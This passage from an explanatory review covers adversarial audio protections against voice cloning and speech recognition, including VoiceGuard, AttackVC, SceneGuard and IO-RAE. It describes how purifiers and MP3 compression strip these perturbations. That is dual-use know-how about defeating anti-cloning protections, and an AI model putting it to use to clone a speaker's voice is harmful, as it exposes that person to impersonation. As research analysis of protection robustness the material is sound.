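Without purification, VoiceGuard was the strongest of the three, but AudioPure undid most of its effect. The argument from hearing predicts this for a masked perturbation. However, AttackVC, which limits only the size of its changes, did no better after purification. The results show that purifiers can remove small perturbations in general, not that masked ones are especially fragile. WaveGuard's transformation helped much less, probably because it damages the voice along with the perturbation. A recogniser can tolerate that damage better than cloning software, which needs the fine detail.

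In a listening test with 20 people, clones from purified recordings also sounded more like the real speaker than clones from protected ones.

Timing puts the speaker at a further disadvantage. Attackers adapt to a recogniser's filter after its owner installs it, whereas a speaker has to publish the recording first and can't change copies that people have already downloaded when a better purifier appears. Fan and colleagues also tested their purifier against a speaker who knew it in advance and optimised against it, and over 80 per cent of clones still passed one of the voice checks. The test covered one protection method and one cloning model, and the speaker had only approximate gradients, so a stronger adaptive protection may be possible. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for voice-cloning models, now re-evaluates protected speech after denoising.

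### Giving up on silence

If software can remove whatever people don't need to hear, a lasting change has to affect something they do hear. The AudioHijack attack shapes its perturbation as room echo for the same reason. *SceneGuard* (2025) applies the idea to voice protection by adding audible background noise that suits the setting of the recording. *SceneGuard* argues that inaudible protections are too fragile, and cites SafeSpeech, an earlier method, for which denoising raised the similarity of the clone from 0.204 to 0.284. Noise removers are an obvious threat to background noise too, because developers train them on just such sounds.

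Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *IO-RAE*, go further and hide the words themselves. Their program finds the key words in a recording, lowers their volume, and covers them with a perturbation that makes DeepSpeech transcribe plausible substitutes supplied by a language model. An authorised listener can reverse the process. The loss has no perceptual term, but the program makes the noise less harsh by replacing the perturbation with its running total. At 16,000 samples per second, this boosts a 100 Hz component by 28 dB and cuts an 8,000 Hz component by 6 dB.

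The protected recordings had a PESQ of 2.41 to 3.02 and an SNR between −12.4 and 3.3 dB, so anyone would hear the change. The score of 4.45 in the paper's abstract is for the recovered audio. The researchers say the noise also keeps human eavesdroppers from understanding the key words, but their only evidence is automatic measures of the whole clip.

MP3 compression cut the rate at which DeepSpeech returned IO-RAE's chosen substitute words from about 96 per cent to between 19.5 and 32 per cent, depending on the speech collection. It hardly affected the rate at which DeepSpeech missed the original words, which stayed at 99 per cent or more. The substitutes depend on a precise pattern, which rounding disturbs, while the original words are faint and buried in noise, so a filter has little to recover. Compression could also stop an authorised listener from restoring the original audio, because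 IO-RAE stores the data for undoing the change in the least significant bits of the samples, and an MP3 encoder doesn't preserve those bits.
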